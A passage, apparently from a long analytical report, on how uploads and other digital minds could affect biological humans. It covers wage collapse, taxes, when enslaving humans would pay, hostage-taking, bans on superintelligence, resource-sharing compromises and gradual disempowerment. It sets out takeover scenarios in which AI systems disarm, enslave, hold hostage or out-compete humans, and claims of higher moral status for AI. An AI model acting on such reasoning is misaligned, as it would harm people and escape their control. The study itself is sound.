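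Physical conflict would also be dangerous for uploads. According to Scientific American, a few large bombs could kill most of them if they lived in a handful of cities. Human governments with nuclear weapons would therefore have some power to deter expropriation. Those weapons would also give uploads a reason to disarm humans, and uploads could plan the disarmament much faster than humans could respond.

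Eckersley and Sandberg think uploading would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson agrees that delay is risky, but says the effects depend on which requirement is met last: cheap computers, brain scanning or good models of brain cells. If it is computers, the change is broad and people see it coming. If it is scanning, people still see it coming, but the change is concentrated in fewer hands. If it is cell models, the change is concentrated and takes people by surprise. He therefore recommends speeding up research on cell models. Computers have improved greatly since they wrote, while researchers still can't scan a whole human brain in enough detail, so a gradual transition may no longer be possible.

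Eckersley and Sandberg also consider whether researchers should publish their software. Openness would make uploading safer if people can keep the computers secure, but more dangerous if they cannot, because it would also help thieves. They tentatively favour open research. Secure computers matter for biological humans in either case, and work on them can start before anyone builds an upload.

### Ownership, insurance and taxes

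The bookkeeper needed $4,800 and had nothing. Hanson advises people like her to diversify before uploads arrive by saving more, buying shares and property, or selling a fraction of their future wages. People with little to save would need somebody to give them shares. Giving $500 in shares to each of eight billion people would cost $4 trillion, roughly 3% of the value of all listed companies. At the growth rate assumed above, each grant would be worth $4,000 after six months. Until then, people would still need other support, and a rule would have to stop them from selling the shares too early.

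Broad ownership also has a political advantage. If a few thousand billionaires owned the upload companies, most biological humans would have no reason to defend the billionaires' property. But ownership protects people only while uploads respect it, so broad ownership does not reduce the risk that Caplan calculated.

Insurance could cover people who didn't expect to lose their jobs. A policy could pay out if average wages fell by half, for example. All the customers would claim at once, which would bankrupt an ordinary insurer, so the premiums would have to be invested in assets that gain value when uploads arrive, such as chip factories and power stations. With the same growth as the neighbour's fund, $1,000 of premiums would become $64,000 within a year.

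Insurance could also discourage theft by uploads. Hanson suggests holding all copies of a person responsible for what any one of them does, with the family of copies buying insurance against fines. The insurer would have to pay for a rogue copy's crimes, so it would want to watch the other copies closely, at a speed human police could not match. This would work against individual thieves, but not if most families agreed to rob humans, because nobody would be left to collect the fines.

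If politicians feel they must act, Hanson would rather they tax uploads than ban them, and give the money to people who have lost their incomes. He expects the economy to grow more slowly with such a tax, but still faster than without uploads. He also points out that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich.

This may overstate the burden on each upload. If wages are already at the lowest level uploads will accept, employers have to pay the tax on top of wages, because otherwise nobody would agree to be copied. There would be fewer uploads, and the owners of companies and land would earn less, but the uploads that did exist would keep about the same wage. The next sections consider whether it is fair to prevent many lives in order to support fewer, richer ones.

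The tax rate needed would fall quickly. Paying every human $20,000 a year would take about 140% of today's world output. If the economy doubled every month, the share would fall to about 2% after six months and about 0.03% after a year. Hanson warns against especially heavy taxes on uploads because they could provoke a revolt. Heavy taxes would also increase *c*, the amount uploads could gain by getting rid of humans, while a low rate would avoid most of that danger.

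Uploads can move by sending themselves over a cable, so a country that taxed them alone might lose them to its neighbours. Several governments would have to agree on a rate before the boom. If a parliament took three months to pass the law during the boom, the bookkeeper would miss three rent payments while the economy grew to eight times its size.

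## Enslavement and the 2002 treaty proposal

Hanson's shared courts would protect biological humans only while uploads regarded them as members of the same society. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the health law specialists Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) predicted that a more capable successor to humanity would not see ordinary people that way. They were writing about genetic change, not software, and proposed a treaty against human cloning and heritable edits to embryos.

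### How posthumans might come to enslave people

Annas and colleagues expect cloning to lead to attempts at "better" children, which, if successful, would create a new species or subspecies. Its members would probably see ordinary humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans first. Annas and colleagues call this potential for genocide predictable, but the forecasts they cite are a biologist's speculation about a genetically enriched class and a series of science fiction novels.

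The fear of being attacked first also applies to digital minds because it does not depend on genes, or even on contempt. Suppose each side would lose everything if the other attacked, but only a tenth of what it has if it struck first. Each side would then do better to strike first if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 10%, and knowing that the other side faced the same choice would make each more nervous. Speed makes the problem worse. If a human government spent a week deciding whether to cut the power to a data centre, a mind running a thousand times faster than a person would experience that week as about 19 years under threat.

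Other parts of the argument apply less well to digital minds. A genetically altered child would grow up in a human family, take about twenty years to reach adulthood, and need the same air and food as everyone else. People would have time to respond, and the child would have reasons to care about them. Digital minds could multiply in a day and do without farmland. Annas and colleagues also base human rights on membership of a common species. An AI system would never have been a member, and an upload would no longer be one, though it would remember belonging.

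### Whether law protects weaker people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks this prediction underrates the law. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) points out that some groups have always been able to enslave others, and that modern societies prevent this with laws and institutions that do not depend on everyone being equally able. For example, the tallest 90% of the population could kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they do not. Bostrom also doubts that enhancement would produce two separate species, and expects a continuum of modified people whose abilities overlap with everyone else's.

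Young children are good evidence for his view. They are far weaker than adults and cannot vote, yet where courts work, few adults enslave them. But adults also have other reasons to protect children, since they were once children and most parents love their own. The record for disabled people is much worse. American states sterilised about 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them disabled, and the Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927. Nazi Germany murdered at least 200,000 disabled people. In these cases the state itself did the harm, so strong institutions did not help.

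The law also fails many people whose abilities are no different from their captors'. *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's literature review, says that about 0.3% of the world's population is enslaved today, mostly through debt. That would be 24 million people, close to the International Labour Organization's estimate of about 28 million in forced labour in 2021. Hanson's historical figures are less reliable. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, says some of the review's claims are wrong. For example, the review puts slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, whereas the 1860 census counted about a third.

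Modern societies therefore show that law can protect weaker people if enough strong people want it to, but not that it would work against a group stronger than the police. Ten officers can overpower even the strongest person, whereas a superintelligence might defeat every army. In a digital civilisation, the police would have to be digital minds, and biological humans would depend on those minds being willing to act.

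Bostrom makes an exception for new beings that could take over the planet. He says the creator of such a being would have to make sure it had humane inclinations, and an AI programmer should have to make a strong case that launching the AI was safer than the alternative. Annas and colleagues would also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the two sides disagree much less about superintelligence than about genetic enhancement.

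### When forced labour pays

Enslaving people for their labour makes sense only if the captor gains more than it would by hiring someone. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) explains when this happens in farming. If good land is free to anyone, a worker will not accept less than he could earn on his own farm, so an employer keeps almost nothing. Landowners can then live without working only if somebody stops the peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three.

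Russia was his main example. The state needed soldiers and gave them land to live on, but peasants were moving away to newly conquered territory. Russian peasants were free before 1550, and a century later they were serfs.

For an individual owner, let *P* be what a worker produces and *W* what the worker costs, with *f* for a free worker and *s* for a slave. The owner gains by switching to free labour only if

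*P*_f − *P*_s > *W*_f − *W*_s

Free workers are usually better motivated than slaves and produce more, but they must also be paid more. Free labour is the better choice for an employer when the extra output is worth more than the extra pay. If the population grows until wages barely cover food and shelter, the extra pay falls almost to zero, and even a slight advantage in output removes the reason to own people. In Domar's words, the slaves become free "provided they stay poor".

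In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested the theory using data from 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found that more land per worker led to more coercion. But Domar admits that serfdom failed to return to England after the Black Death, although workers had become scarce, and he suggests that the landowners were too divided to impose it. Scarce labour raises wages, which gives employers a motive to enslave people, but their ability to do so depends on politics.

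Hanson applies the theory to uploads, whose wages he expects to be close to subsistence. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he says slavery offers little profit at such wages. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* he warns that a minimum wage would change this. If an upload cost $10 a year to run and the legal wage were $100, anyone who ran a secret copy and forced it to work would gain $90 a year. A tax on uploads, which Hanson prefers to a ban, would create the same incentive if it made legal labour much more expensive. Governments that used such a tax to support biological humans would therefore have to look for hidden uploads.

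Caplan thinks most uploads would effectively be slaves because people and courts would not regard them as human. If so, their first owners would be human, and uploads who later gained power would have a grievance against humans. Those uploads would also inherit a legal system that already allowed some minds to own others.

### The upkeep of a captive human

The calculation below compares keeping a biological human captive with buying the same work from a digital mind. It uses the energy figures given earlier and simple assumptions for everything else.

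The land that feeds one person could instead produce about 2 kilowatts of solar electricity, worth $2.40 a day at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose that shelter, clothing and medicine cost another $2, and that one digital guard watches ten captives. If a digital worker costs *p* dollars a day, the captive costs 4.40 + 0.1*p*. Nobody would pay more than *p* for the captive's work, since a digital mind could do it for that price. The captor's daily gain is therefore

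*G* = *ep* − 4.40 − 0.1*p*

where *e* is the captive's output as a fraction of the digital worker's. The table gives the gain for a captive who works as well as the digital mind and for one who works half as well.

| Digital worker | Price per day | Gain if *e* = 1 | Gain if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload on current chips, cheapest estimate, electricity only | $31 | $23.50 | $8.00 |
| AI system as able as a person, on a current chip | $18 | $11.80 | $2.80 |
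| Hanson's upload at the highest likely fee | $2 | −$2.60 | −$3.60 |
| Hanson's upload at the cost of hardware and utilities | $0.50 | −$3.95 | −$4.20 |

The $18 figure is based on the assumptions that human ability takes 10^15 operations per second, and that a chip of that speed uses a kilowatt, costs $30,000 and lasts five years. Captivity becomes unprofitable when *p* falls below $4.89, or below $11 if the captive works half as well. The lower output is more realistic for office work. *The Future of Slavery* argues that threats of pain suited rowing, mining and cotton picking, but complex jobs depend on motivation.

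Enslaving people for office work would therefore be profitable only while digital minds were still expensive, when humans would probably still have most of the power. By the time digital minds could enslave everyone, they would lose money by doing it. This would not fully protect people, because a captor losing $3 a day on each person could stop the loss by letting them die rather than freeing them.

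Forced physical work could stay profitable for longer. If a digital mind cost $2 a day and a robot body added $20 a day, a captive who worked equally well would earn the captor about $15 a day. An AI system that seized power before robots were plentiful would need people to repair power lines and run chip factories, and might force them to do so.

It might not need force, though. If billions of people had lost their jobs, many would do this work for little more than food and shelter, and Domar's argument would apply to them too. But someone already receiving $20,000 a year, or about $55 a day, would refuse a dangerous job that paid $5 a day. Payments that protect people from poverty would therefore also make enslaving them more profitable, and would be safe only alongside an enforceable law against forced labour.

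### Captives worth keeping at a loss

Some captors would not care what the same work cost elsewhere, because they would want the humans themselves.

Scientific research is one possible reason for a digital civilisation to enslave humans. Brain emulation needs recordings from living brains, so human subjects would be most useful while uploads were still poor copies. Once the copies were accurate, a researcher could run the same experiment on thousands of them instead.

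Hostages are more worrying because their value rises with how much others care about them. Suppose a digital civilisation used the Sun's full output, and most of its members would give up a billionth of that power for human survival. A faction that controlled Earth could then demand up to 3.8 × 10^17 watts, about 20,000 times as much power as humanity used in 2019. The same slight concern that might lead a civilisation to spare Earth would therefore also make Earth worth capturing. The captor would have to keep its hostages alive, but not free or comfortable. The majority could remove the incentive by refusing ever to meet such demands, though the captor might doubt that the majority would keep refusing once people started dying.

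War could also produce captives not worth ransoming. According to *The Future of Slavery*, most slaves in history were prisoners of war, partly because an army that could not hold a territory feared that its defeated enemies would recover and retaliate if left free. The army could either kill them or take them away. An AI system that captured a city during a war with another system might face the same choice.

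Finally, some people enjoy dominating others, and uploading would not change that. If one donor in a thousand were cruel enough to keep slaves for pleasure, Hanson's thousand donors would have a 63% chance of including at least one such person, who might have millions of copies. Upkeep of $4.40 a day would not deter a wealthy upload, and the expense might be part of the appeal. Hanson told io9 that human servants could become status symbols among the rich. But a sadist would find stolen uploads easier to obtain and hide, so digital minds would probably suffer more from this than biological humans. That gives ordinary uploads a reason to support laws against such enslavement.

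### Bans from 2002 to 2026

Annas and colleagues wanted to prevent enslavement by preventing the creation of posthumans. Their draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would have required governments to outlaw any pregnancy begun with a cloned or inheritably altered embryo, using criminal law if necessary. Countries could not opt out of individual articles. For enforcement, the proposal provided for national regulators, a conference of member states and a secretariat, which would publicly denounce violators, but it left the details for later.

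The United Nations considered a separate French and German proposal to ban human cloning. Governments widely opposed cloning babies but disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) records that a committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks. McCook reports in *UN bans reproductive cloning* that a slim committee majority backed a legally non-binding declaration in February 2005.

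A more recent proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The institute lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, so opposition to superintelligence crosses the usual political lines.

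A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed an American law, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Who would check | What would happen to states outside it |
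|---|---|---|---|
| Annas and colleagues, 2002 | Pregnancies with cloned or inheritably altered embryos | National regulators and a conference of members | Nothing specified |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Developing superintelligence, until both conditions are met | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| MIRI, 2025 | AI training that uses over 10^24 operations, and some research | Inspectors with physical access to chips, plus interviews and whistleblowers | Export controls, sanctions and visa bans |
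| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | A new federal agency | The United States would seek agreements and use export controls |

The American bill would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with forced closure. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause AI development above 10^25 operations until the new agency was ready. It drew attention again after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but it has not become law, and the new Congress would have to start over on it.

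None of these proposals clearly covers uploads. The Statement would allow a single upload running at human speed because it would not outperform all humans, even though a million fast copies might be as dangerous as a superintelligence. MIRI's inspectors would first determine whether chips were training a new AI or running an existing one. An upload would do both at once, since a brain learns as it works. On the estimate from mouse neurons, it would take 34 days to 15 months to perform 10^24 operations, and the inspectors would need a rule for whether that counted as training.

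Computing limits also become less effective as algorithms improve. If developers found a way to train the same system with a tenth of the computing, a limit of 10^24 operations would allow a system that had previously taken 10^25. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) therefore proposes an international agency that could lower the limit over time. Chips would report their use directly to the agency, so it would depend less on governments' honesty.

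A ban on superintelligence would also have to work much better than a ban on genetic posthumans. According to *Heritable human genome editing*, a European treaty, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, already restricts changes to the human genome. China is not a party to it, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court sent him to prison for three years. The twins posed no danger to anyone, but a single superintelligence might end human control, and it would then be too late to imprison its developer.

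One state's refusal could therefore undermine the whole agreement. Annas and colleagues cite the biophysicist Gregory Stock's objection that every country would have an economic incentive to abandon the proposed treaty and capture the market. A government may expect an enormous advantage from building superintelligence first if it thinks it can control the system, but it has nothing to gain if it thinks the system would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, opens with the statement that superintelligence would lead to everyone's death, so a government that disagreed would have little reason to sign.

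MIRI proposes starting with a coalition led by the United States and China. If those two agreed, they could make it very difficult for a smaller country to buy enough advanced chips. A country outside the agreement could still attract researchers or host secret projects for members. If either the United States or China refused, export controls would not stop that country. Recent talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the forum works by consensus. A coalition could avoid the consensus rule but would still need the most powerful countries.

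Prohibiting digital minds would not protect people once a digital civilisation existed. A ban on holding people captive still could, and it might be easier to enforce for biological humans than for uploads. Hanson says finding enslaved uploads could require continual inspection of every object that might contain a computer. Biological captives need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so a large camp would be hard to hide from inspectors who were free to look. Those inspectors would need the backing of digital minds strong enough to make the captors open the camp.

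## Sharing resources with digital minds

A digital civilisation with no wish to enslave anyone might still let biological humans go hungry if it concluded that the same resources would do more good elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) examine this possibility in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from resources than a human does. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that would gain more from every sacrifice than other people lost. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build such beings, and they list nine ways digital minds might gain more than humans.

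### How a digital mind could gain more than a human

| Route | Why a digital mind might gain more |
|---|---|
| Copying | New minds can start life as soon as there is hardware for them |
| Cost of living | They need no food, housing or medicine |
| Speed | A fast mind can live through centuries in one calendar year |
| Frequency of pleasure | Boredom need not wear pleasures out |
| Intensity of pleasure | Designers might produce pleasures stronger than any that humans feel |
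| Easily satisfied desires | A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist |
| Strength of desires | A mind might want things much more strongly than people do |
| Other goods | It could have more knowledge, achievements and lasting friendships |
| Size | A mind much larger or smaller than a human one might produce more well-being for its cost |

The argument for more intense pleasure comes from evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves them by nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and a designer could make the two equal. The argument about size is that it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most well-being from a given amount of resources. Vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most if well-being grows more slowly than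 resource use as minds get larger, and a few giant minds would if it grows faster.

Strong desires are the least convincing reason to give digital minds more resources, because desires have no natural unit. Making all of a mind's desires a thousand times stronger would not change any of its choices, so we cannot tell from those choices whether it wants things more than a person does. Running a mind faster does not save energy, but it lets one individual use, and perhaps claim, as many resources as a thousand slower ones.

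*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individuals who each gain a lot with groups that gain a lot only because they have many members. The difference matters to anyone who doubts that many small benefits can outweigh a large one. Suppose that some money could keep one human alive for a month or give each of a million digital minds an extra hour. Someone who adds up the hours would choose the digital minds, while someone who compares individuals one at a time would choose the human. Both would choose a single digital mind over the human if the money could keep that mind alive for a thousand years.

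The number of digital minds will probably matter first, according to a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025 (Caviola and Saad, 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds*). The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 on AI and AI policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined digital minds more narrowly than this report does, as computer systems that have experiences and roughly human or greater capacity for well-being.

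The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimates of the chance that one would exist were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. If the first were an AI system built by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to have as much total capacity for well-being as a billion humans within five years. Starting from one mind, that capacity would have to double every two months. Most respondents doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much to the total in the first ten years.

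Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. On timing, at least, their result matches a larger survey they cite, in which the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public gave even odds of digital minds existing by 2050. Agreement between the groups is not strong evidence, because nobody has a record of forecasting anything similar.

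### Total welfare and equal rights

A utilitarian would compare how much good each unit of energy does. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that could support either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year. If all these lives are equally good, the budget does 120 times as much good when spent on the digital minds. If the number of digital minds were fixed, they would eventually have all they could use, leaving something for humans. But digital minds can be copied, so there could always be another one to support. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to such "super-beneficiaries" and let humanity perish once people were no longer useful.

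Equal rights could have much the same result. Suppose a government pays a billion people a basic income of $20,000 a year, and 999 billion digital minds then become citizens. If the budget stays the same, each citizen gets $20, which might support a very cheap digital mind but not a human. Paying citizens according to how much they would benefit would be even worse for humans, because a sum that supports a human for another day might support a digital mind for another year. Economic growth would not help if the number of citizens grew just as fast. The digital minds would also have 99.9% of the votes, so they could rewrite the budget and property law.

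Humans might reply that it is acceptable for a community to favour its own members, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to defend the oppression of other races. They also point out that a digital colleague may be more a part of someone's community than a stranger on another continent is. The principle is also dangerous for humans if they are a small minority, since digital minds could use it to favour their own kind.

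A safer approach is to find rules that people would accept for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom adopt the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They imagine that people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely limit this, perhaps by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share one vote with all their copies. Applying the same rules to digital minds would not discriminate against them.

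Vote-sharing suits uploads because each one is copied from a person who already had a vote. AI systems have no human original, so somebody would still have to decide how many votes the first AI systems received.

### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing a very rich civilisation's resources. The bottom row gives their estimates of how good the third would be. The zeros are simplifications.

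| Share for super-beneficiaries | Share for humans | Value to a utilitarian, compared with the best option | Value to humans, compared with the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Close to 0% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.99% | Perhaps 90% or more |

The compromise is attractive while nobody knows which side will end up in control. Given the values in the table, a utilitarian should accept it if there is more than a 0.01% chance that humans would otherwise take everything, and humans should accept it if there is more than a 10% chance that they would otherwise get nothing. It also suits people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

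If the civilisation used the Sun's full output, a 0.01% share for humans would be 3.8 × 10^22 watts. That is almost 5 terawatts for each of eight billion people, more than the United States uses in total. The share would also be about seven times the power lost by leaving a simple opening in a Dyson swarm to let daylight through.

The 90% figure is based on the assumption that people would care very little about getting even richer. Suppose instead that each doubling of a person's power supply is worth the same to them. Starting from today's average, the compromise would give people 31 doublings and having everything would give them 44, so they would get 70% of the possible gain. Even so, few people would risk extinction for the remaining 30%.

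### Where the compromise fails

The compromise works badly before the civilisation expands into space. If digital minds and humans had only Earth to share, 0.01% of its land would give each person less than two square metres. Today's cropland covers about a thousand times as much land. Even if crops were as efficient as possible, 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would feed fewer than two billion people. Humans would need a far larger share at the start, when digital minds would also be short of land and power.

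The choice of which resource to divide also matters. People could keep the whole planet under a 0.01% rule for energy, but not under the same rule for rock, because Earth makes up so much of the rocky planets' mass.

Other groups may want the same treatment. Shulman and Bostrom note that outdated digital minds might also earn too little to survive, and that their owners might delete them after very short lives. Such minds would have a strong claim to support. If every group that could not compete received 0.01% of all resources, ten thousand groups would take everything.

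Uploads could also claim part of the human share. Suppose uploads counted as human, started out as numerous as biological humans, and doubled in number every month. Each person's share would start at trillions of watts, but after about 29 months it would be less than the 10 kilowatts of sunlight needed to grow one person's food.

The compromise is least secure with a strict maximiser, an agent that always chooses the greatest total. Once it had won, it would have no reason to settle for 99.99% of the resources. On current chips, an AI system with human-level abilities might use about a kilowatt. At that rate, the 0.01% of the Sun's output reserved for humans could run 3.8 × 10^19 such systems, nearly five billion for every person. A maximiser that believed these systems had good lives would regard the human share as a terrible waste.

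### Whether some minds could count for more than people

A utilitarian could favour digital minds even if each counted for no more than a person. Philosophers also disagree about whether a greatly enhanced being could have a higher moral status than a person, in the way that most people think a person has a higher status than a sheep. If it could, it might be permissible to do things to humans that are now forbidden.

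*Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) explains Allen Buchanan's view that personhood is a threshold. On this view, anyone who can reason about what to do and hold others to account is a person, and all persons have equal status. A superintelligence with these abilities would be a cleverer person, with no more right to experiment on humans than a professor has to experiment on a struggling student. Equal status protects humans' bodies better than their incomes, because it also gives 999 billion digital citizens a claim to the basic income.

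In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) argues that people's protection against being sacrificed is very strong but not absolute. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if it were the only way to prevent a very large number of murders. McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose abilities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most advanced animals. If humans have more protection than animals because of their greater abilities, supra-persons should have more protection than humans. Otherwise, something else must explain the difference, and being human is a poor explanation because many people accept that human embryos have less protection than adults.

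If some digital minds were "supra-persons", with a higher moral status than humans, it might be right to sacrifice one human to save a thousand others, but wrong to sacrifice one supra-person to save the same thousand. In an emergency, such as a failing power grid, humans would then be the first to lose electricity.

Agar goes further and argues that a big enough gain in reasoning could raise a being above persons in moral status. He accepts that small differences in ability do not affect status, just as a language school puts students with slightly different levels of Spanish in the same class but moves a much better student to a higher one. As evidence, he points to the three levels that already exist, occupied by rocks, animals that can feel, and persons. Since reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks it unlikely that persons are the highest possible level.

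Three levels are not much evidence, especially since humans drew up the list and put themselves at the top. Agar admits that nobody can describe what would qualify a being for the fourth, because anyone who fully understood the required reasoning could do it and would therefore qualify. He concludes that people should defer to sincere beings with greater abilities, as a weak student of mathematics defers to a strong one. But a digital mind that wanted human land would have an obvious motive to claim a higher status, and humans could check neither its reasoning nor its sincerity.

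If Agar is right, the main danger to humans lies outside emergencies. People feed carrots to rabbits and perform lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and monkeys don't get those treatments ahead of human patients. Beings with a higher moral status than persons, which he calls post-persons, might be equally entitled to use humans for their own benefit. He thinks it would be wrong to risk creating them, because nobody has a duty to create such needy beings and their needs would take priority once they existed.

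Douglas (2012) replies in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* that monkeys do badly partly because people mistreat them, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would always act morally. If morality required post-persons to compensate humans for any harm, humans might end up no worse off. Douglas adds that post-persons might have such good lives that creating them would be right even if humans were worse off. He compares this to adding people to a world that has only animals, which would harm the animals but is not clearly wrong.

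Unlike the point about good lives, the point about compensation would help biological humans, because it would give them a claim to payment even if their status were lower. Douglas also suggests that existing people could become post-persons themselves, but this would not help those who refused.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss another reason not to create super-beneficiaries, the view that morality is about making existing people happy rather than creating new happy people. A strict version is hard to accept, since it would give people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Giving some extra weight to people who already exist is more plausible, and it would support setting resources aside for them. But super-beneficiaries would also count as existing people once they were created, so this argument protects humans only if they act on it beforehand.

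### Replacement by minds that share human values

Digital minds could displace humans even if they kept human values. Health services already refuse some treatments because the money would save more years of life elsewhere. Suppose uploads kept that rule and a comfortable human life cost $20,000 a year. At Hanson's figure of 50 cents a day for an upload's hardware and utilities, the same money would support about 110 uploads. Even uploads who loved their own grandparents could then vote to stop paying for strangers who refused to give up their bodies.

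Most people do not apply such calculations everywhere. They look after elderly relatives, protect rare animals and respect the property of people who waste it. Uploads might do the same, but the more resources humans need compared with uploads, the stronger these attachments would have to be.

People might also choose to be replaced. They could grant votes and property to digital minds because refusing seemed like slavery, then upload themselves to escape illness and old age. If the biological population shrank by a tenth each year in this way, net of births, it would fall from eight billion to under a million in about 85 years. This could happen without anyone being forced, although the last generations would have less choice than the first as schools and hospitals closed.

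Replacing biological people with digital minds would be a disaster if the digital minds had no experiences. A median estimate of 90% that digital minds with experiences are possible leaves a 10% chance that they are not. In that case, a civilisation could fill the galaxy with digital minds that seemed happy but felt nothing. Asking uploads whether they were conscious would not settle the question, because an accurate copy of a person would say yes whether or not it was.

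The answer may also depend on what well-being is. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* notes that digital minds might have few conscious experiences but strong desires, so the amount of well-being in the same future could differ between theories. Keeping some biological humans would insure against a mistake, because their experiences are not in doubt. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected well-being would still gamble on a 90% chance of being right, but someone who especially wanted to avoid an empty universe would not.

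### AI that cares about all sentient life

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, proposes building AI that cares about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said this might be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too. He thinks people feel empathy because they understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves.

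The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them. Eight billion humans would be 0.0008% of a population of one quadrillion. If the AI divided the Sun's output equally, each human would still receive about 380 gigawatts and be very comfortable. If it maximised total well-being, humans might receive nothing. Patel's objection is stronger when applied to control, which was his concern, because a group that small would have almost no influence over a civilisation run for everyone equally.

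Sutskever's account of empathy also gives humans some reason to worry. If a mind cares most about others that resemble it, an AI would care more about other AIs than about people. Two of the models in Cassel and colleagues' experiments were kinder to models from their own family.

Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best aim. He thought limiting the power of the strongest superintelligence would help, though he was not sure how to do it. He also warned that people might dislike what a very powerful system did if it pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly. He reluctantly suggested that, in the long run, people could become part AI through brain implants. This would let them take part in decisions, but it would not protect anyone who did not want an implant.

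### A guaranteed minimum

A more dependable safeguard would be to guarantee humans a minimum share of resources, whatever moral theory the digital minds came to believe. To avoid the problems of a fixed Earth, this minimum would have to be enough food, energy and living space for everyone or 0.01% of the civilisation's resources, whichever was larger. Land set aside for humans could provide some of that food, energy and space. Each person born could receive one share and divide it with any copies they made, so that copying would not dilute other people's shares. Uploads would keep the shares of the people they were made from, so the rule would not discriminate against them.

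Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing a large majority of digital minds to want to preserve such an arrangement and to pass that preference on to the successors they design. They acknowledge that engineering a mind to consent is troubling, since many people would object to parents choosing a child's loyalties by editing its genes. But programmers have to give an AI some preferences, and a mild respect for humans need not conflict with the rest of its personality. They compare the arrangement to protecting the elderly, white rhinos or the British royal family. The monarchy's official grant was £132 million in 2025–26, about 0.01% of British public spending.

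Giving humans a small share of resources would also be easier to sustain under competition than giving them a large one. Suppose one group of digital minds gives humans 0.01% of its resources each time its economy doubles, and a rival group gives nothing. After a thousand doublings, the first group would be only about 10% smaller than its rival. If it gave away 10% each time, it would be less than half its rival's size after seven doublings.

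## How humans could be neglected without hostility

A guaranteed minimum would protect people only as long as somebody kept paying it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, businesses and cultures could stop looking after people even if no AI system attacked them or tried to seize power. Many separate decisions to replace people with cheaper and better machines could each seem reasonable to whoever made them, yet together leave people unable to influence what happens to them.

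### What institutions need from people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions can't function without people. A government that let its farmers starve would lose taxes, soldiers and food, so it has a reason to keep them alive even if they can't vote. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

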